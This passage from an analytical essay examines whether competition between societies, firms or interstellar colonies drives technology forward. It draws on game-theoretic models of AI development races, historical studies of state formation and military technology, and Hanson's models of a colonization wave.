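However, states can only copy what they think will work, and the European powers before 1914 mostly drew the same wrong lesson from Prussia's victories. A threatened state may also look for allies instead of new weapons, as republican France did with tsarist Russia. Both points weaken the case that Waltz's claim implies capability must rise.

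### Firms and families

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander extended this kind of reasoning far beyond war in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In Alexander's account, a multipolar trap begins when competitors find that they can do better by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others have to follow or lose. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but worse off.

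One of his examples is a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more. Higher wages would raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would put him out of business, so he keeps wages low. Many of those rivals may be in the same position. In another example, parents compete for houses in good school districts. Some take a second job so they can bid more, and others then have to do the same. If nobody had taken a second job, each family would have ended up in the same house and had more time at home.

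A manufacturer faces selection as well as fear, because a generous firm may go bankrupt. A family that refuses a second job survives but lives somewhere it likes less. Neither case has much to do with new technology. A competitive trap raises technological capability only if greater capability helps people win.

Alexander gives four reasons why such traps have not already reduced everyone to bare subsistence:

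- *Spare resources.* Like Assadi, he thinks today's surplus relieves the pressure for a while. He compares it to the brief feast when a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor.
- *Physical limits.* Even a slave owner who cares only about profit has to let his slaves eat and sleep, because exhausted people get less done.
- *Competition to please people.* A coffee plantation has to sell coffee that customers want and offer jobs that workers will accept.
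- *Coordination.* Laws, guilds and social customs can punish people who gain by making everyone worse off.

He expects technology to weaken at least the first three. For example, a coffee-picking robot would remove the plantation's reason to treat its workers well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has criticised the essay's account of where such competition leads.

Firms' need to please customers also complicates the argument that competition produces technology nobody wants. Firms may race to develop a product faster than any of them would have chosen, but if customers are eager to buy it, somebody wants the result. Competition between firms is better evidence for unwanted speed or risk than for unwanted technology.

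### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that risk mathematically. The model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but it applies to any technology race in which coming first brings a large advantage. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

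If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same level of safety, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

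Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and when they have more information about their rivals. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas one that knows nothing has to choose a single level of safety for every situation. With five uninformed teams, halving the enmity between them reduces the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

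Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. With *µ* = 10, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Secrecy can also increase the risk. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if each also knows the other's.

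Cutting corners gains the teams little, at least in the uninformed case. All five choose the same safety level, so each has a one-in-five chance of winning, the same as if all were fully careful. With full enmity, a team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.20 if everyone took every precaution.

The model is less relevant to unwanted technology than its title might suggest, because it assumes that every team wants a successful AI and that none can stay out of the race. It shows how competition can make teams develop a technology more dangerously than any of them would like, but not how it can make them develop one they don't want.

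### Would distant colonies arm against each other?

In a 2018 article for the magazine Nautilus, Torres extends the security dilemma to a humanity spread among the stars. Colonists would adapt to different environments, alter their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages and religions. They might eventually understand each other too little to trust each other, and then even peaceful societies would arm.

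On Earth, a government can break this spiral by enforcing the law on everyone, but Torres thinks no government could respond in time across interstellar distances. A message takes 20 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Deterrence might also fail, because with billions of civilizations within reach, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish, and a sufficiently powerful weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. A society could then have reason to attack a neighbour that had done nothing, in case the neighbour attacked later.

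Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) argues more broadly against expansion into space. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists six dangers that Deudney describes, including more violent wars and the emergence of populations alien to one another. Deudney worries that equipment able to push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, which illustrates Jervis's second condition. Gottlieb replies that installations spread through the solar system would also be better at stopping natural asteroids, so the total risk might not rise.

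The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture of perpetual fear largely flawed. He thinks that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that societies that no longer evolve biologically will leave them behind. This is a weak reply to the security dilemma, which can arise between states that want nothing from each other. It also fits poorly with his argument that an agent devoted to making spaceships would easily outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its values, since that competition is also a form of selection, though not a biological one.

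Gottlieb's objections about distance are better. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. He thinks delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, and that only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes. He cites a stricter estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take up to about three months one way and armies up to about six. On that estimate, Mars could share a government with Earth, but Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, could not. Torres's argument is therefore weak for a colony on Mars and stronger for colonies around other stars.

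Ćirković also thinks that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. They could destroy whatever an invader had come to steal, and the invader could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Torres also discusses weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release.

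These are good arguments against wars of conquest. But Torres's frightened society wants to remove a threat, not take anything, so it would not care if the defenders burned their own resources. It might only need to hit a planet, which is much easier than invading one. The defenders' warning time depends heavily on the attack's speed. Defenders who see an attack leave from ten light-years away have 30 years to prepare if it travels at a quarter of the speed of light, but little more than one year if it travels at nine-tenths.

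Torres underestimates how much distance would hamper an attacker. An attacker ten light-years away sees its target as it was ten years earlier. If the attack then takes forty years to arrive, it reaches a society fifty years older than the one its planners saw. By then the target may have new defences, or settlements elsewhere that can retaliate. A first strike is worthwhile only if it destroys nearly everything that could strike back. Torres's argument that victims could not identify their attacker also depends on a great many civilizations existing, so it applies much less to the first few colonies, which would know who their neighbours were.

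If defence is as strong as Ćirković thinks, a colony could fall far behind its neighbours without much danger, so it would have little reason to keep up. If attack is easier, the delays would make the pressure worse than on Earth. A colony's information about its rival would be years out of date, so matching the technology it knew about would not keep it safe. It would have to prepare for anything the rival might have invented since, and the only firm limit on that is physics.

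## What does the historical record show?

Some societies had dangerous neighbours for centuries, while others were surrounded by ocean or had a single government ruling everyone within reach. If competition drives technology forward, the exposed societies should have advanced faster, and the sheltered ones should sometimes have stopped or gone backwards. Historians can check this only roughly, because the exposed societies also differed in other ways, such as trading more and having more ideas to borrow.

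### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is farming. Because farming fed more people per acre, farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Assadi thinks most people in the Stone Age would have rejected this outcome if they had been able to choose together. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi does not consider it a mistake, since nobody made the decision to adopt it.

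Skeletons generally support the claim about health. In many regions, early farmers had more tooth decay and more signs of anaemia and infection than the foragers before them, and they were often shorter. Height depends partly on ancestry, so Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric European skeletons with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, Neolithic farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected. Some anthropologists warn that bone lesions can be misleading because they take time to form. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a clean skeleton, while one who survives for years leaves a scarred one, so the cemetery with more lesions might belong to the healthier population. This is a good reason to interpret lesions carefully, but it doesn't explain the difference in height as well.

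DNA also helps show how farming spread. In 1991, Sokal and colleagues found that genetic differences across Europe partly followed the dates at which farming arrived, as expected if farmers migrated with their crops. Assadi relies on this study, and later work on ancient DNA has strengthened it by showing that Europe's early farmers descended mostly from people from Anatolia. Within Anatolia, though, the first farmers seem to have descended mostly from local foragers, so people there took up cultivation without much migration.

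Migration can happen without conquest. Settled people can have children closer together than people who have to carry them from camp to camp, so farmers may have outnumbered foragers without often fighting them. There was certainly violence in early farming Europe, but in the well-known massacre at Talheim in Germany, both the killers and the dead seem to have been farmers.

Competition with farmers also cannot explain why anyone started farming. People did so independently in several parts of the world, including the Fertile Crescent, China, Mexico and New Guinea, when they had no farming neighbours. A ratchet effect might explain it better. A band plants a little to get through a bad season, more of its children survive, and soon the band is too large to live on wild food. People can choose each step and still end up unable to go back, even if they have no rivals. So the spread of farming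 into Europe is good evidence that one way of life can replace another without making people healthier, but weaker evidence that rivalry between societies was the cause.

### War and large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues tried to predict where large states formed in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Their computer model divides the map into squares of 100 by 100 km, and each farming square begins as an independent community. A community can have "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that burden a community but let huge numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy. Left alone, communities lose these traits much more often than they gain them. But states with more territory and more of the traits tend to win wars, and a conquered community may then copy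 its conqueror. Copying becomes more likely as military technology improves. In the model, that technology first appears next to the Eurasian steppe, the home of horse-riding nomads, and spreads outward.

The team then compared the simulation with historical atlases. For each of 2,647 farming squares, they calculated how often it had belonged to a state larger than about 100,000 km² in each of the three millennia, giving 7,941 data points. The full model explained 65% of the variation. Without the effect of spreading military technology, it explained only 16%. The simulation also matched the broad order in which large states appeared, first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, and much later in Japan and northern Europe.

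In *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), Madge, Colavizza and colleagues rebuilt the model and got a similar fit. They also tried a version in which states prefer to attack weak neighbours instead of picking targets at random. The table shows the share of the variation that each version explained.

| Period | Original model | Rebuilt model | Rebuilt, attacking the weak |
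|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

The model with smarter aggressors fits the historical record much worse. Large states quickly fill all the available land, including parts of sub-Saharan Africa where they were historically rare, and the starting location of military technology hardly affects the result. This is a problem for a simple version of the argument from competition, because real rulers presumably looked for weak victims, yet large states did not spread everywhere. Either something outside the model held conquerors back, such as disease or the difficulty of supplying an army, or the original model fits the record partly for the wrong reasons.

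Madge and colleagues also found that the model predicts little about particular states or wars. Most simulated states consist of a single square or a few, because each has at least a 5% chance of falling apart in every two-year step. At that rate, half would be gone within 27 years. Across the whole map, the locations of simulated attacks were a poor match for those of recorded battles. Even in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, where the records are better, simulated attacks usually explained only 10% to 40% of the variation. That is a weak result for a theory about war, although the list of battles came from Wikipedia and probably had many gaps.

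Bennett (2022) proposes a different mechanism in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. In his model, a state's warrior class keeps growing after the state has run out of land it can conquer. Eventually there are too many warriors for the land to support, and the state splits in a civil war. The two halves have separate supply bases, so one may be able to reach territory the old state could not. New states therefore spread mainly through collapse. An earlier version of this model explained 60% of the variation in where large states formed, nearly as much as the simulation by Turchin and colleagues, so we can't tell from a good fit which mechanism was at work. Bennett still needs outside threats to explain why the largest states grew so quickly after 600 BCE. He attributes this growth to an arms race with nomadic confederations on the steppe.

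Both models take the most important military inventions as given. They help explain how competition could produce large, organized states, which count as technology under Bostrom's broad definition, but they don't explain why people invented cavalry.

### What came before better weapons?

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, to record which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had. The societies come from 35 regions around the world and span almost 10,000 years. The team then looked for conditions in one century that predicted more advanced weapons in the next.

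Military technology tended to advance when the world's population was larger, when a region was closer to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and when iron and cavalry had spread there. Speaking a language related to that of well-armed societies also helped, and higher farm yields helped less reliably. The size of a society and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

The result for population supports an explanation that doesn't involve competition. In a model by Rein Taagepera and Michael Kremer, technology grows at the rate

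d*T*/d*t* = *kNT*,

where *T* is the existing level of technology, *N* is the world's population and *k* is a constant. More people have more ideas, and more existing inventions give them more to build on. If population and technology both double, technology grows four times as fast, and nobody has to be afraid of anyone.

However, world population has only one value at any date, so these data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that rose steadily over thousands of years. Closeness to the Silk Routes is also ambiguous evidence, because regions that exchanged knowledge also came into contact with each other's armies. Arabian societies were fairly small when they adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade connected them more closely with the Roman and Persian empires. They may have been copying something useful or preparing for dangerous neighbours.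 Turchin and colleagues left direct measures of conflict between societies to future work, so the study lacks the most obvious test of whether competition improves weapons.

A year later, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used the same databank to study why societies became larger and more complex. It tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best models combined farming with military technology, and the spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect. Trade, irrigation, religion and class inequality added little or nothing. Models that combined farming with the useful functions of a state, such as building roads and managing trade, fitted far worse than those that combined farming with war.

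The team measured how much war a society faced by how advanced its weapons were, so the study cannot show whether war improves technology, although its result looks like strong support for competition. They defend this measure by arguing that people buy expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them, and they found a correlation above 0.9 between their weapons score and a separate measure of the severity of war. Using weapons to measure war is reasonable for a study of why states grew.

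The 2022 study also contains evidence against endless growth. It measures a society's scale by combining population, territory and the size of the largest city, and its equation for scale leads to a plateau. With the published coefficients, a society that has farmed for 3,000 years and gets one tonne of grain per hectare settles at a scale of about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and about 6.0 with both. Each unit stands for a tenfold difference, so the second level is about 25 times higher, but after reaching it the society grows only very slowly. By Turchin and colleagues' account, the territory of the largest empires fluctuated around 3 million km² for nearly two thousand years after the cavalry revolution, until gunpowder raised the limit. War was common in that period, so competition can apparently keep societies near a ceiling for a very long time without pushing them through it.

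*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports many decreases in the complexity of societies in both statistical reconstructions and historical data, though increases seem to have been more common.

Missing data have caused problems for Seshat before. In 2019, the team published a letter in *Nature* arguing that beliefs in moralizing gods appeared only after societies had become very large. Beheim and colleagues pointed out that 61% of the data points on these beliefs were missing, and that the team had treated the gaps as evidence of absence. The team retracted the letter and published a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which keeps the main conclusion. The military data are probably better, since weapons and walls leave more traces than beliefs do, and the 2021 study did not fill in missing scores for military technology.

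### Europe's gunmakers

Early modern Europe is probably the best example of rivals pushing each other's technology forward. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, points out that Europeans did not start with an advantage. Gunpowder and firearms came from China, and Japanese soldiers learned to fire muskets in volleys about 20 years before western Europeans did. But by the late 17th century at the latest, western Europe was ahead of China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire. One earlier sign came in 1572, when Venetian founders examined Ottoman cannons captured at the battle of Lepanto and judged the metal too poor to reuse without adding better metal.

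Hoffman used prices to measure progress. If many small gunmakers compete, the price of a gun stays close to the cost of making it, so if the price falls and cheaper iron or labour can't explain it, gunmakers have found better methods. In *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest*, an earlier version of the paper, Hoffman reported that artillery, handguns and gunpowder all became relatively cheaper between the 14th and 18th centuries in his data from England, France and Germany. The price of an English pistol fell by 83% relative to that of a spade between 1556 and 1706, or about 1.2% a year. After allowing for the cost of labour and materials, productivity in making weapons grew by roughly 1% a year, which was extraordinary before the industrial revolution. French infantrymen also improved, from about one successful shot every five minutes in 1600 to two a minute in 1750.

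The price records are patchy, and the German ones cover only about three decades around 1400. The records also don't capture improvements in tactics, training and ships, so they probably understate how much more effective European forces became.

Hoffman explains this progress with a model of war as a tournament. Two rulers can fight over a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost to raise an army and then decides how much to spend on making it stronger. A ruler's chance of winning is equal to his share of the two armies' total strength. If a unit of strength costs one ruler *c*₁ and the other *c*₂, each does best by spending

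*P* × *c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)².

With a prize of 100 and equal costs, each ruler spends 25. They would have the same even chance of winning if each spent only 1, but then either could gain by spending more. If one ruler has to pay three times as much for the same strength, each spends 18.75 and the disadvantaged ruler wins only a quarter of the time, so his expected gain is 25 − 18.75 = 6.25. If raising an army also has a fixed cost of 10, he doesn't fight. His stronger rival then has nobody to fight and little reason to improve his weapons.

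In Hoffman's model, rulers learn how to make better weapons by spending on war. Progress therefore requires frequent wars between well-matched rivals who spend heavily, use gunpowder and face few obstacles to adopting new methods. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries. China often had no equal nearby, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were less useful than cavalry. India in the 18th century had constant war and rulers who quickly bought the latest weapons, but it produced few innovations of its own. Hoffman argues that this was because Indian rulers found it politically difficult to raise money for war. If he is right, a society can face intense competition and still depend on others for new technology.

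Europe's kings wanted military progress because victory could bring them land and glory, while their subjects bore most of the burden. The case fits Schmookler's point about rulers better than it fits a race that every participant regretted. Hoffman also notes that some of Europe's largest conquests, especially in the Americas, owed more to disease than to guns.

### Japan, China and Tasmania

Japan is the most famous example of a society that seems to have given up a decisive weapon. Portuguese traders introduced guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then deliberately went back to the sword. Guns allowed a peasant to kill a samurai from a distance, which offended the warriors who ran the country. The Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, brought gunmaking under government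 control and gradually ordered fewer guns.

Historians have since corrected much of this story. The Japanese never gave up guns. Lords kept them in their arsenals, the shogun's forces used them against the Shimabara rebels in 1637–38, and farmers owned many, mostly to protect their crops from wild animals. But large-scale war ended after the Tokugawa defeated their last major rivals in 1615, and the sea kept foreign armies away, so the government needed few new guns whether or not it preferred swords. Political unity therefore probably mattered more than any decision to renounce the technology. As Dafoe's theory implies, a sheltered society was freer to neglect its weapons.

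This lasted about 240 years. American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting a civil war with imported rifles and artillery.

The Ming dynasty ended its great voyages for somewhat different reasons. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets from China to South-East Asia and India, with some ships reaching East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages and let most of its ocean-going fleet decay. The voyages cost a great deal and did more for the emperor's prestige than for his treasury. The Mongols also threatened the northern frontier, and in 1449 they captured an emperor. Private merchants kept sailing, often illegally, and Chinese warships drove off the Portuguese in the early 1520s, so China did not cut itself off from the world as completely as popular accounts often suggest.

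China still had rivals on land, so competition gave the court a reason to abandon one technology in favour of others. Unity also made the decision unusually effective, because a single court could end official voyages for the whole of China, whereas Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal had turned it down. Britain did eventually exploit China's weakness at sea, in the Opium War of 1839–42, but that was four centuries after the last voyage. If the theory allows a delay that long, it's hard to see how any single case could refute it.

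Tasmania was far more isolated. Rising seas separated it from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants no longer made bone tools or caught fish with scales, although their ancestors had done both. In a 2004 paper, Joseph Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass their teacher by luck or insight, which is more likely if there are more learners. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

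−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577),

where *α* measures how difficult the skill is to copy, *β* how much learners differ, and *N* the number of learners. A skill survives only if *N* is at least e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is 7 times *β*, about 620 people are enough, but if it is 9 times *β*, it takes about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, though nobody had decided to give it up.

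Critics have questioned both the model and its application to Tasmania. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of foragers' tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on population size. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found little archaeological or ethnographic evidence linking population to complexity. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because other food gave them more for the same effort. In support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools.

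Neither explanation gives rivalry much of a role. Tasmania had several peoples who sometimes fought each other, but this did not preserve their tools. Similarly, Hawaii's chiefdoms fought for generations without metal weapons, and Turchin and colleagues note that a single ruler united the islands only after he obtained Western arms in the late 18th century. Competition seems unable to raise technology much unless societies also have enough people, materials and outside ideas. Isolation protected the Tasmanians only until 1803, when the British settled the island. Within about thirty years, violence, disease and exile had destroyed most of the Aboriginal population, though their descendants live there today.

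### Different branches and missing evidence

Other societies developed sophisticated technology by unusual routes. *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, which became a complex, powerful hierarchical society in North America without writing, and Pacific islanders who learned to navigate with charts made of sticks. The Khitans of north-eastern Asia ran two systems of government side by side. The essay argues against dismissing such cases just because they did not lead to the industrial revolution. Historians disagree about what made that revolution possible, so nobody can say with confidence which earlier branches were dead ends. It is also circular to define a civilization by its roads and monumental buildings and then conclude that all civilizations converge on them.

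These examples show that people can reach similar ends by different means, but most of the examples concern government, record-keeping and navigation. In the 2021 Seshat study of military technologies, by contrast, Turchin and colleagues found that more and more regions came to share at least ten of the same ones, beginning between 3000 and 2500 BCE. Competition may force connected societies to have similar weapons while leaving them much freedom in other areas. Even in war, the better-equipped side sometimes lost, as when the Sea Peoples overcame some Bronze Age states despite lacking much of those states' technology.

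All of this evidence comes from what survived. In the second century CE, the Kushans built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet tall at what is now Peshawar. They were taller than almost anything in Rome at the time, but after repeated lightning strikes nothing was left of them. *No True Scotland* uses them to illustrate how much complex technology may have vanished without a trace. Stone walls and metal weapons last much better than wooden buildings, textiles or spoken poetry. Turchin and colleagues chose to study military technology partly because war leaves so much evidence.

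This could bias the record in either direction. Researchers may exaggerate convergence because the technologies that vary most between societies are the ones that rot. But they may also underestimate selection, because societies that lost early and completely left the least behind. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, adds that military historians can slip into treating technology as the cause of events without stating or defending that view. A historian who knows that the winning army had better guns can easily overlook other armies that had better guns and lost.

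### Is the pressure weaker now?

Robin Hanson thinks selection among cultures has become unusually weak. In his view, war drove most cultural change in the farming era, and capitalism drove most of it in the early industrial era. Since about 1900, nations have increasingly restrained capitalism, and since the Second World War activists have changed shared values very quickly. People are now so rich, healthy and safe that a culture can adopt harmful habits without soon suffering the consequences. Values therefore drift, and Hanson thinks they drift on average away from what would help a culture last.

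He expects this to end eventually. Capitalism might regain its influence over culture, or insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might replace the present civilization. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. Ten more doublings would take them past the present population of the United States, though birth rates could easily fall long before then. Their success would fit poorly with a theory that competition raises technology, because they restrict many technologies. They can do this partly because a heavily armed state protects them. While that protection lasts, selection through birth rates could favour less technology.

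Assadi suspects that competition has eased only temporarily, but this depends on growth ending. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then push people back towards subsistence. Low birth rates in rich countries seem to count against this, but selection could raise them again, because people who want large families have more children, some of whom will also want large families.

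Even if Assadi is right, strong selection would return only after growth and technological change had slowed, which is a problem for the argument that competition drives civilizations toward maximum technology. If progress slowed because people had already discovered nearly everything that physics allows, competition would return too late to explain those discoveries. Competition would matter more if people had stopped early because they thought they had enough, since scarcity and renewed rivalry might then force them to start again.

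## What does Hanson's model of interstellar colonization show?

Settling other stars might bring strong competition back even if people stayed rich, because nobody owns the stars and the best ones could go to whoever got there first. Hanson (1998) modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Earlier writers had mostly relied on intuitions about what advanced societies would be like. Some thought that life fills every niche, while others, such as Carl Sagan and William Newman, expected aggressive civilizations to destroy themselves before they spread far. Hanson instead asked what behaviour would remain at the front of a wave of colonization after a very long time, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

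### A race between seeds

In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, which is a craft that can start a colony, lands at an oasis and uses the resources there to grow. The colony later launches more seeds toward oases further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. Each colony makes its own decisions, and colonists' values vary enough for some lineages to spread faster than others.

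The number of surviving seeds that a colony can expect to deliver is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources it has at launch after paying for its launch equipment, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey on average. A colony that waits longer has a larger *R*. Tougher seeds cost more but survive better, so they raise *C* and lower *A*. Flying further raises *A*.

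Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeds travel at half the speed of light and that half of those still flying fail every light-year. A colony that launches 1,024 seeds can expect one to survive to ten light-years, because 1,024 halved ten times is 1. The table shows how fast a lineage advances if its colonies wait different lengths of time and then send seeds as far as they can while still expecting one survivor.

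| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance (light-years) | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 56 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 10 | 120 | 8.3% |
| 200 | 65,536 | 16 | 232 | 6.9% |

The colonies that wait 100 years advance fastest. Those that leave after 50 years miss the period of fastest growth, and those that wait 200 years gain only six light-years from the extra century. Hanson shows more generally that if the failure rate in flight is constant, colonists at the front don't launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow.

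Colonists could also aim for more than one surviving seed. If a colony sends its 1,024 seeds only nine light-years, it can expect two survivors, so its descendants could double every 118 years. But they would advance at only 7.6% of the speed of light. After 1,000 light-years they would be about 1,100 years behind the lineage that flies ten light-years at a time and would find the best oases occupied.

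A lineage that averages more than one surviving seed per colony could spread faster by launching sooner or flying further. The lineages that stay at the front have given up that whole surplus for speed, so on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another. A lineage that tried to go faster still would average fewer than one and die out. The front therefore moves at the greatest speed at which colonists can still replace themselves.

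### What is a better seed worth?

With a constant failure rate *m* per light-year, a seed survives a journey of *x* light-years with probability e^(−*mx*), so a colony must send an average of *A* = e^(*mx*) seeds for each survivor. Halving *m* replaces *A* with its square root. If a colony needs a trillion seeds for one survivor, halving the failure rate cuts that to a million, so the tougher seed is worth making even if it takes almost a million times the resources. Halving the rate again cuts the number to a thousand. Even a 10% reduction in the failure rate would cut a trillion seeds to about 63 billion, which would justify using almost 16 times the resources on each one.

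Hanson notes that the same arithmetic applies to any innovation that lowers the failure rate everywhere. Colonists who cared only about staying at the front would therefore have a strong reason to want better technology, if there were any left to find.

Hanson also concludes that colonists would have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. Once the wave moves steadily, a colony's value depends only on its position relative to the front, so a colony 50 light-years behind the front in a million years will be worth as much as one 50 light-years behind it today. Colonists would be much less patient about returns that stayed in one place, because the front in the example above moves another 100 light-years away every 1,200 years.

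Hanson says only that this result may be relevant to future models of research. If we extend the example so that each colony spends a tenth of its resources on research, it could launch 922 seeds instead of 1,024 and would have to aim for about 9.85 light-years instead of ten. Its lineage would advance only about 1.3% more slowly, so even a modest discovery could make up for the lost speed. But if rivals could copy the discovery, they would get the extra speed without spending resources on research, and the lineage that did the research would fall behind. Competition at the front could therefore encourage or discourage research, depending on how easily discoveries spread.

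### A race that begins after technology matures

Hanson leaves research out because he assumes that technology no longer changes. He considers this plausible once physical laws are well known and people have explored a very wide range of designs. In Bostrom's terms, the colonists start out close to technological maturity, so the model isn't evidence that competition brings civilizations to that point.

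In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson restated the argument without the equations and set it a million years in the future. He again assumed that technology had almost stopped improving, and added that nearly everyone had access to the same technology. He also argued that the race could not begin much earlier because, until growth and innovation in the economy around Earth slow down, a later expedition with more money and better equipment can overtake colonists who left without permission.

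The race would come too late to explain most technologies, as would the strong selection that Assadi suggests will return after growth ends. But the race might still push colonists to find the last few improvements in speed or toughness.

The timing also gives a central government a chance to prevent the race. Hanson imagines a government that keeps all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years, with each colonist working to stop neighbours and descendants from changing. If that personality favoured slow expansion, the colonists would spread slowly. But the government would have to be in control when competitive colonization first became possible, because once a varied group of colonists got far enough ahead, no threat or reward from the centre could reach them in time to matter.

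### Who has to take part?

The model depends on a lack of property rights. If colonists could reserve an oasis before reaching it, they would gain nothing by arriving first. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Colonists might still cooperate locally. In the 2008 essay, Hanson describes long "threads" of related colonies that keep outsiders away and agree not to send seeds to the same oasis. These groups would waste fewer seeds, so competition could favour them. Their cooperation would make the front more efficient, and probably faster, but would not end the race.

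Like Ćirković, Hanson assumes that an established colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. A colony that drops out of the race therefore keeps its own oasis, unlike one of Schmookler's tribes, and loses only the chance to claim new ones. Hanson accepts that some colonists might be happy to lose if winning demanded too much of them. But he allows that colonists might have the resources to build weapons able to destroy a distant oasis, which could bring back the pressure to keep up.

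Hanson says the argument also needs personalities that stay stable enough across generations, enough variation among them, and enough generations for selection to work. He gives at least a 5% chance that the whole set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. That is a bold claim about such a distant time, but it is far weaker than a prediction that all civilizations will end up this way.

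### What the wave leaves behind

Some seeds land late or fall short by bad luck, so many colonists end up behind the front. Other colonies already hold the best oases there, and a seed may find its target already taken. Hanson finds that these colonists' lineages fall further behind with each generation on average. Their colonies stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones, but they won't tolerate very slow growth because they still value being close to the front.

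A wave of colonists with mature technology could therefore pass through a region and leave most of its resources alone, because collecting all of a star's light, or mining the star itself, might take too long. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He used this to explain how colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago, even though a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found none with as much as 1% of its light blocked. If they did, astronomers might find a distant active front, fewer fast-growing resources nearby than they would expect from physics, and the wreckage of old seeds.

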